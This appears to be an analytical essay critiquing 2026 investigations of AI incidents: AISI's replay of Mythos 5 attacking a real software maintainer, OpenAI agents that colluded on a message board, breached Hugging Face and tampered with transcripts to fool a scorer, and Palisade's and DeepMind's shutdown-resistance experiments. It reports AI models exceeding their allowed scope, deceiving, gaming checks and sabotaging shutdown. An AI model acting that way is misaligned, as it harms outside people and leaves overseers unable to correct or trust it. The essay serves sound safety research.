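When a run grows longer than the text a model can take in at once, the software has the model summarise its work so far and continue from the summary, a step called compaction. In AISI's report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used this step to run experiments. They produced a summary of the incident run as it stood just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, and added up to 16 clarifications, including that the agent was on the live public internet and that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets.

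They then let a model continue the task from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access generated replies to the model's commands. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, for a total of 225 per model. Separately, they asked the model direct questions about the maintainer.

With about four clarifications, more than half of Mythos 5's answers began to describe an attack as harmful and out of scope. But it still attacked in all 25 continuations that included all 16 clarifications. A model with a true attack rate below 88% would do this less than 5% of the time. When the researchers also added a section telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25.

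This is better evidence than another reading of the transcript, because only the clarifications vary. The starting point still matters, though, because the summary describes an attack already under way, with one malicious message posted and further steps planned. The other models received Mythos 5's notes as if the notes were their own, so in their case the experiment tests whether they will abandon an attack that another model began. The researchers also counted preparing a harmful action as continuing the attack.

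Mythos 5's summary had called real people "personas", and they also replaced this with neutral wording in every condition before adding any clarifications. The model therefore had less excuse in the replay than in July, but the replay is also weaker evidence of what it believed then.

Järviniemi and colleagues wrote some of the clarifications by looking at the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, then removing or countering those reasons in the summary. This method is sensible, but it tailors the clarifications to changing the model's answers rather than its behaviour, so some gap between the two was likely. This tailoring does not easily explain why the behaviour did not change at all, since several clarifications included explicit statements that the targets were real people or out of scope.

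### Two ways of asking

In the replay, six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. But when the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

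The questions are not equivalent, because a model that doubts the maintainer exists can still answer that an attack would harm real people, since others might install the software. The harm question also hints at the right answer. Most models gave that answer consistently, however many clarifications the summary contained, so their answers reveal little about how they read the evidence. Mythos 5's answers varied with the evidence, so its gap is more informative. The researchers could have asked the harm question of models whose target really was fictional. If those models had also said "yes", the gap would mostly reflect the question.

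Even if the gap is real, the models may not have acted against their own judgement. Models explicitly reasoned about harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs where they attacked, depending on the model, so in many runs the researchers' question may have raised a consideration that the model had overlooked while working. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, which would fit this explanation.

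All three models with a clear gap on the simpler question come from Anthropic, so the report's claim that such gaps occur in models from different companies depends on the harm question. Järviniemi and colleagues disclose this dependence beside the six-of-seven result and plot the results for the simpler question in an appendix, but their closing discussion repeats the six-of-seven result without the qualification. The finding about Mythos 5 holds on both questions.

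### Leaving out GPT-6 Astra

The seven models do not include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues tested it but left it out of the main replay results because it showed too much simulation awareness, meaning that it often said it suspected its surroundings were simulated. The exclusion is reasonable for this experiment because clarifying that the maintainer is real can hardly work on a model that thinks the whole environment is made up.

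This choice was still made after seeing the model's output, and the report gives no cut-off. In AISI's separate evaluation of 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the replies to its commands were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and the other models in under 10%. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed in the replay, and GPT-6 Astra was included in that evaluation despite its 89% rate.

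The researchers also interpreted similar statements differently depending on the model. They treated GPT-6 Astra's suspicion as a reason to set its results aside, but Mythos 5's insistence that the maintainer was simulated as a symptom of bad reasoning. This can be defended, because GPT-6 Astra was right about the replies, while the summary gave Mythos 5 no good grounds for its belief about the maintainer. But a simulator was playing the maintainer in the replay too, so a model could believe this for a bad reason and still be right.

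AISI's exclusion of GPT-6 Astra probably does not make the results look stronger, because the model attacked more than any other except Mythos 5 in the 100 scenarios. An appendix reports its replay results, so readers can add them to the analysis.

### Fifteen bad arguments on one side

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 likely engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion let it finish its task. Much of their evidence is a list of 15 types of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. The most common, found in 90% of responses, was that the maintainer's project contained an instruction file for Anthropic's coding assistant, which supposedly showed that the maintainer was a planted AI agent. Another was that the date was 2026, supposedly a sign of a synthetic environment, although Anthropic had deployed Mythos 5 that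 June. All 15 types support the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and the researchers observed no clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was real.

According to an appendix, they made the list by collecting invalid arguments they had seen in models' responses. They then classified whether each type was present in a given response. They knew throughout that the maintainer was real, and they do not describe having anyone who didn't know this judge the arguments, or using a fresh set of responses for the counting.

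People in this position could produce a one-sided list even if the models made bad arguments in both directions, because readers look for mistakes when a conclusion is wrong and easily miss a bad argument for a right one. Suppose a model had argued that the maintainer must be real because the account was older than the exercise. That argument is weaker than it sounds, since the designer of a careful simulation could backdate an account. But the researchers had added the account's age to the summary as a clarification, and in another clarification they called a message from an outsider "an unstageable real signal". They were unlikely to list the same arguments as clearly invalid when a model used them.

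The researchers' knowledge could explain the one-sidedness, but only if it gave them a severe blind spot or if the responses contained few bad arguments for "real". Suppose there were 15 types of such argument and the researchers had a one-in-ten chance of noticing each. They would miss all of them about 21% of the time (0.9^15). With only five types, they would miss all of them 59% of the time. Mythos 5 probably offered few arguments for "real", because it often said the opposite. Other models often concluded that the maintainer was real, which gave the researchers more chances to find bad arguments on that side.

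Many of the entries are bad arguments regardless of who the maintainer was. In three, the model argues that the target is part of the exercise by assuming that the attack is. In another, it cites its own earlier message as evidence. The instruction file is more debatable. Järviniemi and colleagues say that a human developer who uses AI explains the file equally well. However, a designer building a target for AI agents might be somewhat more likely to include one, which would make the file weak evidence.

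The list also affects the comparison between models, because every entry supports "simulated" and a model that answers "real" will score low however carelessly it reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that the counts fall as answers become more truthful. Mythos 5's top score therefore partly reflects how much more often it gave the wrong answer. Counting bad arguments only among responses that concluded "simulated" would have separated careless reasoning from wrong answers.

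Another experiment supports the motivated reasoning explanation without relying on the list. The researchers took the 25 continuations in which Mythos 5 attacked despite all 16 clarifications, and asked it about the maintainer after every turn. As the attack went on, it said more often that the maintainer was simulated. An LLM grader judged whether the new evidence in each run supported a link between the maintainer and the exercise. It found evidence against a link in 18 runs, no evidence either way in six, and evidence for a link in one. The grader saw the commands and replies but not the model's reasoning, so Mythos 5's justifications could not influence it as they had influenced Anthropic's monitor in September.

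A model that assumes from the start that most exercises are simulated might argue one-sidedly, but contrary evidence should not make it more convinced. A model that does become more convinced might be trying to stay consistent with its earlier actions rather than to finish the task. AISI could test for a motive by designing an exercise that allows only real accounts as targets. A model that reasons towards finishing its task should then start making bad arguments that people are real.

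The quoted passages of reasoning are weaker evidence than any of this. According to AISI's captions, the researchers cherry-picked many of them "for clarity" from a few random examples that a classifier had flagged. The passages prove that a model can write such things, but they are a poor guide to typical reasoning because researchers selecting for clarity are least likely to pick muddled passages, in which a model wavers or has several reasons at once. The examples in the appendix on invalid arguments are more representative because the researchers chose them at random, although only from responses that the classifier had flagged for the relevant type.

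### A hundred new scenarios

The incident suggested a hypothesis about how models behave when a hard exercise offers no legitimate way forward. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tests it on 100 new scenarios written by a language model. Each scenario gives the tested model a difficult cybersecurity exercise and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The model works in a simulated environment for up to 200 turns, and graders record how far it goes through five stages, from investigating an outside target to trying to deliver malicious code to it.

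AISI first reported results from this evaluation in September for OpenAI's models, and in October for eight models, including Mythos 5. The table shows those results alongside the results from the two versions of the replay.

| Model | Runs of the 100 scenarios | Tried to deliver malicious code | Replay: attacked while saying it would harm real people | Replay: attacked while saying the maintainer was real |
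|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Left out | Left out |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Yes | Slight at most |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Yes | Slight at most |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Yes | Slight at most |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Did not attack | Did not attack |

Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 often continued the attack in the replay but hardly ever reached delivery in the new scenarios. The replay's looser definition of an attack explains some of the difference, and the rest is probably because the replay started from Mythos 5's half-finished attack. The replay alone would have made these models seem much more like Mythos 5 than they are.

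The 60% figure is much stronger evidence that Mythos 5 is prone to such attacks than the July transcript is. AISI investigated that transcript because something had gone wrong, but in the new evaluation it counted every run, including the harmless ones. The main outcome is also based on what the model did, so it depends less on what the model wrote about its beliefs. AISI had published its description of the stages a month before the October report, so it had little room to change them to fit Mythos 5's results, unless it had already run the model by then.

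Each of the 100 scenarios appears five times in the 500 runs, so the runs are not all independent. Even with only 100 independent observations, the standard error on Mythos 5's 60% is about five percentage points. Its lead over GPT-6 Astra is then roughly four standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

The 60% comes from an evaluation that deliberately puts models under pressure, since the instructions for writing its scenarios described the kinds of situation likely to elicit the behaviour. It is therefore not a rate for ordinary cybersecurity tests. In AISI's real exercises in July, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions of any kind in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because it ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs. The researchers also revised the LLM graders' instructions until the results matched their own judgement, which makes the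 grading more accurate by their standards without making it more independent of them.

Some of the September findings come from only ten scenarios, which Souly and colleagues analyzed in detail because they had most often led GPT-6 Astra to attack in early testing. The model asked permission for a specific action in 82% of these runs, and in 44% it treated an automated "please proceed" message as approval. Adding a line that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope cut its attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. This comparison is informative because it used the same ten scenarios with and without the line, but the percentages describe the cases where GPT-6 Astra behaved worst.

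### Why newer models attack less

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) starts from a wider set of real transcripts, covering the worst run and the eight others in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions. In six of those eight, the model repeatedly guessed at the password of the evaluation computer, and in five it tried to plant instructions for AI systems that might review its code, as XenoSpectrum reports. These runs show that the behaviour took several forms, but identifying what separates bad runs from good ones also requires the 34 in which Mythos 5 stayed within bounds.

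AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer models show much less of this behaviour. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", while AISI concentrated on how the model justified its attack. The two descriptions are compatible, but the charge of dishonesty needs support from evidence about what the model believed. If Mythos 5 had sincerely and reasonably taken the maintainer for a fictional character, the fake accounts would have been part of a game rather than dishonest.

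The two teams also emphasize different explanations for the improvement. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI warns that the cause could instead be evaluation awareness, a model's stated suspicion that it is being tested. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. A model that suspects such a test may behave well for that reason alone. Both explanations could be partly right, and neither team claims to have ruled out the other's.

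Unless Opus 5.5 voiced suspicion in almost every run, AISI's data rule out stated awareness as the whole explanation. Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in 300 runs, including any in which it voiced no suspicion. If it attacked in those runs as often as Mythos 5 did in its own, 60% of the time, the chance of seeing no attacks in even ten of them would be about one in 10,000 (0.4^10).

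Mythos 5 may still have been aware of the test without saying so. When AISI asked it afterwards what the evaluation was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of its answers, although it had raised the idea in only 2% of runs. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but the difference suggests that a model's written reasoning can omit much of what the model can recognise.

Anthropic could test the training explanation directly by running AISI's scenarios on the unreleased version of Mythos 5 that it trained with extra alignment environments. If that version attacked less and was no more suspicious that it was being tested, training would be the better explanation.

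The zero for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring than the zero for Opus 5.5. When GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, which may no longer stop models as they become more capable. Opus 5.5's reasoning was mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

### How independent the two teams were

AISI (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent, and Anthropic uses the same word for AISI's. The teams wrote separate reports and used different methods. But Järviniemi and colleagues also say they worked closely with Anthropic and that both groups shared and discussed findings during the investigation. A small number of researchers at each organisation could analyse the unredacted transcripts.

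The two investigations also shared tools and ideas. AISI's simulator was an adapted version of Petri, an auditing tool published on Anthropic's alignment site in 2025. Anthropic's Opus 5 ran the simulations and classified the outputs, and it was also one of the models under test. AISI had also read the September assessment in which Anthropic proposed that Mythos 5 reasoned selectively in favour of its task.

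By collaborating, each team could correct the other's mistakes, because Anthropic knows how it trained the model and AISI knows how it built the exercises. But their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between teams that had analysed the same transcripts separately. If two independent findings each had a likelihood ratio of 3, together they would multiply the odds by 9, but two reports of one shared finding would multiply them only by 3. This case falls somewhere between the two. The teams' different emphasis on evaluation awareness suggests that they did not simply settle on a common account.

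Both organisations also published findings against their own interest, namely AISI's admission about its set-up and Anthropic's harsh description of its model.

A more independent check may come from METR, the nonprofit that is also investigating Anthropic's incidents. AISI said in October that it was sharing the transcripts and relevant access with METR for an independent review, which does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. METR (2026), published on November 9, summarizes an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, but it covers the model's ability to carry out AI research. With the unredacted transcripts, METR could ask people to judge the 15 types of argument again, along with the arguments that models gave for the opposite conclusion, without telling them whether the maintainer was real.

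## The outside investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

By the autumn, METR had already helped to investigate a larger incident at OpenAI. The investigators and the company agreed on the questions before the investigators saw the evidence. This stops an investigator from inventing a question to suit a striking transcript, but it leaves open which transcripts to read, what counts as an answer and who decides that.

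In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, as proof. The company launched at least tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and offline. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They broke into parts of its production systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until July 20.

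### Seven questions and what they left out

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits between July 29 and August 16. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. The agreement limited them to seven questions:

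1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally, only for testing, or with a view to release?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
3. What was the sequence of key actions?
4. What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it evolve?
5. Did the agents take active steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did different instances collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of the benchmark contribute to the misbehaviour?

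The first six closely resemble questions that METR had published on July 28, the day before the agreement, so the investigators did not derive them from the transcripts. OpenAI asked for the seventh.

The investigation excluded three other topics from METR's list: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach and the company's own response. The omission of training matters most, because an investigation with this scope can find that the benchmark contributed to the misbehaviour, but not that the training did. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain settings, which might explain why they took assignments from one another, but Wijk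 and colleagues could not pursue this.

The agreed period ran from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. The period excluded the improvised message boards that agents had used in training since May and a further compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure on July 19. The investigators also could not query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had also blocked its own researchers from using that model. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other 5% or so.

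OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 verbatim passages from chains of thought. OpenAI allowed them to publish thirty, and they paraphrased others. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and Wijk and colleagues changed structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting. They stand by their conclusions and say OpenAI removed nothing else important to them, except where the text notes it.

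In answering the second agreed question, Wijk and colleagues describe the instructions only in general terms and do not reproduce the prompt. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report also omits the prompt.

### Turning 1,300 transcripts into findings

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later estimated that these covered only about 30% of the messages about the attack. For the third visit, it used a simpler rule and supplied 1,196 transcripts from July 7 to 13 that mentioned the main message board's location. The two sets overlap and together contain about 1,300 transcripts.

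To test whether the larger set was complete, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random messages from the board and had AI agents look for the senders. The AI agents found the exact action that sent 93 of the messages and a probable sender for six more. One miss in 100 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 5%, so the set probably includes nearly every agent that wrote on the board. Figures drawn from the set describe only those agents. For example, Wijk and colleagues report that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined the attack. That percentage applies to agents that were already cooperating against the rules, not to the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched.

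The board held about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. Text-matching rules reduced these to more than 70,000 messages and files and sorted them by type, such as questions or results. An AI analyst then drew up 56 categories of work, which Wijk and colleagues call flawed but detailed, and another model assigned messages to them. The investigators later grouped these categories, combining transcript tampering and tricking the automated scorer into one because the classifier kept confusing the two. This was a sensible way to avoid false precision, but it means that their charts of activity no longer show how much of the agents' work went into altering records, which is part of the fifth question.

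Individual actions in the transcripts had no timestamps. The investigators found moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example from a web server's reply, and estimated the times in between by counting steps. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of predictions were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered stretches where times were easy to estimate. The method is accurate enough to show that hundreds of agents joined the attack on the same morning, but less reliable for deciding which of two agents had an idea first.

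To study the agents' behaviour, Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript twelve times, looking for something different each time, such as attempts to deceive humans. They call these passes sweeps, and devised eight during the second visit and four during the third. One of the last four looked for transcript tampering. They added it after following up an earlier sweep for deception and finding altered records that it had missed. They had little time to read the results of some other sweeps, including those on joint projects and team structures. The report's contents therefore depended partly on what they had already found and on how much three people could read in the time. But they also reported sweeps that found little or nothing, such as one for agents manipulating their chains of thought to fool the scorer.

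Because access was staggered, Wijk and colleagues could have separated exploration from testing. They could have settled their definitions and classifier prompts on the first 285 transcripts, applied them unchanged to the thousand or so new ones, and labelled anything devised later as exploratory. This would have been a small version of preregistration, in which researchers record their analysis before seeing the data. The test would have been imperfect because OpenAI had picked the first batch for signs of intrusion, which alone might make rates differ between the batches. Each visit also lasted only two days, which left little time for this.

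### Why the agents attacked

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to compute the flag for any task. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag by an unintended route. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand this scorer rather than to steal answers.

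The figures behind this conclusion come from 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. AI analysts read the agents' transcripts and tagged each agent with every reason they detected.

| Reason detected | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer, or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
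| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents had both of the top two tags (97 + 89 − 100), so the tag counts are weak evidence of which motive mattered more. The ranking comes from an AI analyst that then chose one primary motive for each agent. It chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%. If a quarter of the first group belonged in the second, each motive would account for about 45%. Errors on that scale are possible because the categories overlap. For example, an agent that wanted to read other runs to learn how the scorer had judged them would fit either category. Wijk and colleagues say they had no time to inspect this analysis carefully and that the two motives were often ambiguous.

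Their conclusion is still plausible, because an agent that can already compute every flag has little use for a list of answers. But the sampled agents joined after others had found a way in, and the agents that started the attack may have had different reasons. The search for Hugging Face credentials apparently began with an agent that wanted a restricted dataset of another model's runs on a similar benchmark. A later coordinator reasoned that it "could retrieve prior agents' hidden logs for exact task". Both seem closer to the second motive, although such logs might also have revealed something about scoring.

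Later accounts of the finding expressed less uncertainty. METR and Redwood told Fortune that learning how to trick the scorer was "the main reason" for the attack, and Forlini calls it "an elaborate cover up". OpenAI's report, published the same day, gives the other motive, saying that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". The difference matters because taking an answer is ordinary cheating, whereas studying a scorer to fool it is preparation for deceiving an overseer. The tags could support either description, but OpenAI offers no count for its version and does not explain why agents that could compute the flags would have needed the solutions.

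### How many agents wanted to alter their records

The fifth question, about concealment, does not specify whom the agent must be concealing something from, or whether thinking about concealment counts. A classifier run over the whole set estimated that at least 20% of agents "expressed clear interest" in tampering with their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues think it applied the definition too narrowly and missed cases. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the scorer, were about 50%.

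In a set of 1,300 transcripts, 20% is about 260 agents and 50% is 650. If the transcripts were a random sample, the standard error on the 20% would be only about one percentage point, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the definition. Wijk and colleagues put the lower figure in the main text and the higher one in a footnote, whereas someone looking for a striking number would have done the opposite. They do not report how often the classifier was wrong in either direction. People could have estimated its error rates by coding a random set of excerpts without seeing the classifier's verdicts.

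The answer to the fifth question also depends on whether it is about evading automated checks or humans. An AI analyst reported that agents reasoned very frequently about evading automated security checks, but found only rare and weak reasoning about evading humans. A reader could honestly answer "yes, on a large scale" or "hardly at all, when it came to humans".

Some agents went beyond showing interest and successfully altered passages in about 7% of the transcripts. All the alterations that Wijk and colleagues noticed were small, obvious tests. More skilful alterations would be harder to notice, so the figure is a minimum. Wijk and colleagues argue that if agents had managed something much more ambitious, intermediate attempts would probably have shown up as well. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the agents improved in small steps.

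The messages on the board provide a partial check on the transcripts, because an agent would have to falsify both to leave a consistent story. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never succeed. However, OpenAI copied the board on July 20, the day after agents gained the kind of access that would make such changes fairly easy. The investigators had no transcripts from that period because it was out of scope. The date limit therefore weakened their check on evidence from within the agreed period, as well as limiting the topics they could cover.

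OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found altered passages in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements can be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from those transcripts, or if OpenAI meant a narrower kind of tampering. Neither report resolves this, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

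### An AI analyst that made excuses

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, many of them running to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. It produced well over a thousand pages. It also missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. In addition, it invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

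A footnote describes a more revealing error. One agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The AI analyst that wrote up the episode did not clearly state that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then asked a second AI analyst to review the behaviour, and it replied that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change and, as far as the agent that submitted it knew, the repository's owner might have approved it too.

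The second review made the account worse because both analysts were biased in the same direction. If two reviewers each miss 30% of deceptive acts independently, they will both miss only 9%. If they miss the same acts, they will both miss 30%, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models in the attack, often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but are not confident that they would have noticed.

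Findings that a behavior was rare or absent are the least reliable when the analyst is sympathetic to the agents. The investigators report that agents rarely tried to deceive humans, and that only three to six of them even considered alerting anyone to the misconduct. An analyst that excuses deception will tend to undercount attempts to deceive, so the first finding is weaker evidence than it would be from a hostile analyst. A sympathetic analyst has less reason to undercount agents that considered alerting someone, since doing so reflects well on them.

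In September, Anthropic's monitor flagged far more of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning. Wijk and colleagues could have tested for a similar effect with little extra work by running the sweep for deception twice, with and without the chains of thought, and having people read the cases where the verdicts differed. A model from another developer would have provided a further check, if OpenAI had allowed it to read the transcripts.

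### What OpenAI's report emphasised

OpenAI's report presents the incident as an "outlier scenario", in which impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents happened to coincide. The report also records that an agent requested a file on a shared message board on May 12, and that agents were reaching the internet through the same software by May 26. On June 27 staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run that was using an improvised message board, and advised that it did not need to be stopped. OpenAI's review of one training run also found that agents probed infrastructure outside their task more often as training went on. Whether the incident was an outlier depends on which behaviour one counts, because a breach of another company's production systems was rare but unauthorised communication and probing were not.

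OpenAI's evidence about the benchmark is stronger. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there. This supports a "yes" to the seventh question, although it doesn't distinguish impossible tasks from very hard ones. OpenAI could test the difference by giving agents tasks that people have solved but models have not.

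The report also stresses safeguards that were absent from the tests. In a new evaluation built after the incident, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and software it uses in its products. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and gives neither the number of runs nor the underlying rates. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI expanded that monitoring in response to this incident, so detecting the same incident is an easy test. A fairer test would use incidents that nobody had studied when designing the monitor.

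### Who should set the scope

Critics object that the company under investigation defined the period, limited the questions, withheld the main model and could redact the result. They add that METR and Redwood depend on the company's goodwill for access to the next incident, and some conclude that nobody should call the investigation independent. The investigators' admission about their drafting gives the critics some support. Such pressure can influence choices that readers never see, such as which of two accurate descriptions to put in a summary, without making any sentence false.

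In OpenAI's defence, it invited the investigators back twice, and the extra access changed the findings. On August 3, the investigators had proposed a broader set of data but offered to proceed without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose that option because collecting the data would take too long. The investigators' next draft stated that the transcripts covered only a minority of the activity. OpenAI confirmed this with a larger sample, collected the fuller set and invited them back. On that third visit, they discovered the altered records. Because the investigators could state the limitations of their data, OpenAI had a reason to provide what was missing.

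Early access was valuable too. Wijk and colleagues arrived while OpenAI was still reconstructing events, and could question nine of its researchers. Without their investigation, the public would have had only the company's account of the agents' motives, which is less convincing than theirs. These benefits are a good argument for accepting the terms in July, when the alternative may have been no outside investigation. But they do not show that the terms were good, since early access would have been just as valuable if the terms had allowed wider questions.

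According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. At OpenAI, it could not run the main model, and the role of training was out of scope. The article also reports that METR has collected 44 cases of agents faking results, escaping from tests or working against what users wanted. Those cases could be used to study whether there is a broader pattern, a question the investigation excluded. Outsiders also need evidence to check the findings. Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript, but only thirty verbatim passages from this incident are public, so nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the count of the 100 agents' motives.

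## Shutdown and blackmail demonstrations and their re-analysis

The investigators of the 2026 incidents started from a harmful act and looked for its cause. Researchers who demonstrate misbehaviour in a laboratory usually start from a behaviour they fear and search for a set-up in which a model shows it. Such a search can show that a model can behave in that way, but it biases estimates of how often the model does so and can also bias explanations of why.

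Suppose a researcher writes 200 prompts that each threaten a model with replacement, and runs each prompt once. The model hands over its work in 199 runs and deletes its successor's files in one. If she reports all 200 runs, readers learn that the model can delete the files and that it did so in 0.5% of her runs, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01% to 2.8%. Readers would still learn that the model can do this if she reported only the failure, but they would see one deletion in one run instead of one in 200.

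Suppose a researcher tries 200 prompts once each, and the model deletes files in response to one of them. Rerunning that prompt would show whether the failure was a fluke. If every prompt had the same 0.5% chance of producing the failure, at least one of the 200 would produce it about 63% of the time, but that prompt would rarely do so again. If the model instead deletes files in 90 of 100 reruns, the failure is repeatable. But the 90% applies to a prompt she selected because it worked. If the other 199 prompts never produce the failure, the average across all 200 is 0.45%. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use, because nobody knows how often real users create situations like these.

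Every prompt in the search contained a threat to the model, so any failure would have looked like self-preservation. But the model may delete files whenever its instructions conflict, even when nothing threatens it. To find out, the researcher has to rerun the prompt that produced the failure, once with only the threat removed and once with only the conflict removed.

### Palisade's shutdown experiments

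Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents and briefs policymakers on them, published *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* in July 2025. It gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, a notice warned the model that requesting the next problem would shut down its computer. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs.

When Palisade added an instruction to "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still resisted in some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied with that instruction. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, with or without it.

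A Palisade researcher later said that the team had found the behaviour on roughly the second thing it tried, and that people who didn't know this were right to be cautious. Such a short search left little room to pick a freak result. Palisade went on to run more than a hundred experiments with different prompts, models and settings. It published the transcripts and code, so outsiders can see the variants that produced little resistance as well as the striking ones.

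Commenters objected that the instructions conflicted, since a model cannot both finish the problems and let the computer shut down. Palisade responded by testing four clearer prompts, which reduced resistance. However, codex-mini, another OpenAI model, still prevented shutdown in 47% of runs after being told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task".

### The DeepMind re-analysis

At about the same time, *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) tested the same objection at Google DeepMind. Rajamanoharan and Nanda built a similar environment and ran each variant 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. A run in which the model first looked through the files therefore counted as a failure, whereas Palisade would have counted only successful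 sabotage as one.

| What the model was told | Immediate compliance | What the result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% | Little, because many failures were harmless, such as saving work |
| A shutdown notice may come, and it must comply | 84% | The idea that instructions make no difference |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% | A drive strong enough to override clear instructions |
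| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% | A strong survival drive that appears only when the model itself is at stake |
| Original instructions, with shutdown requested only after the task | 100% | A strong aversion to shutdown as such |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda also searched through prompts, but for one that produced compliance. They revised the wording after reading Gemini's responses, and enough revisions could probably remove almost any behaviour. To guard against this, they tested the final wording on o3 and o4-mini, which they had not used to develop it. Neither model resisted in 500 runs, which is compatible with a true resistance rate of up to about 0.6%.

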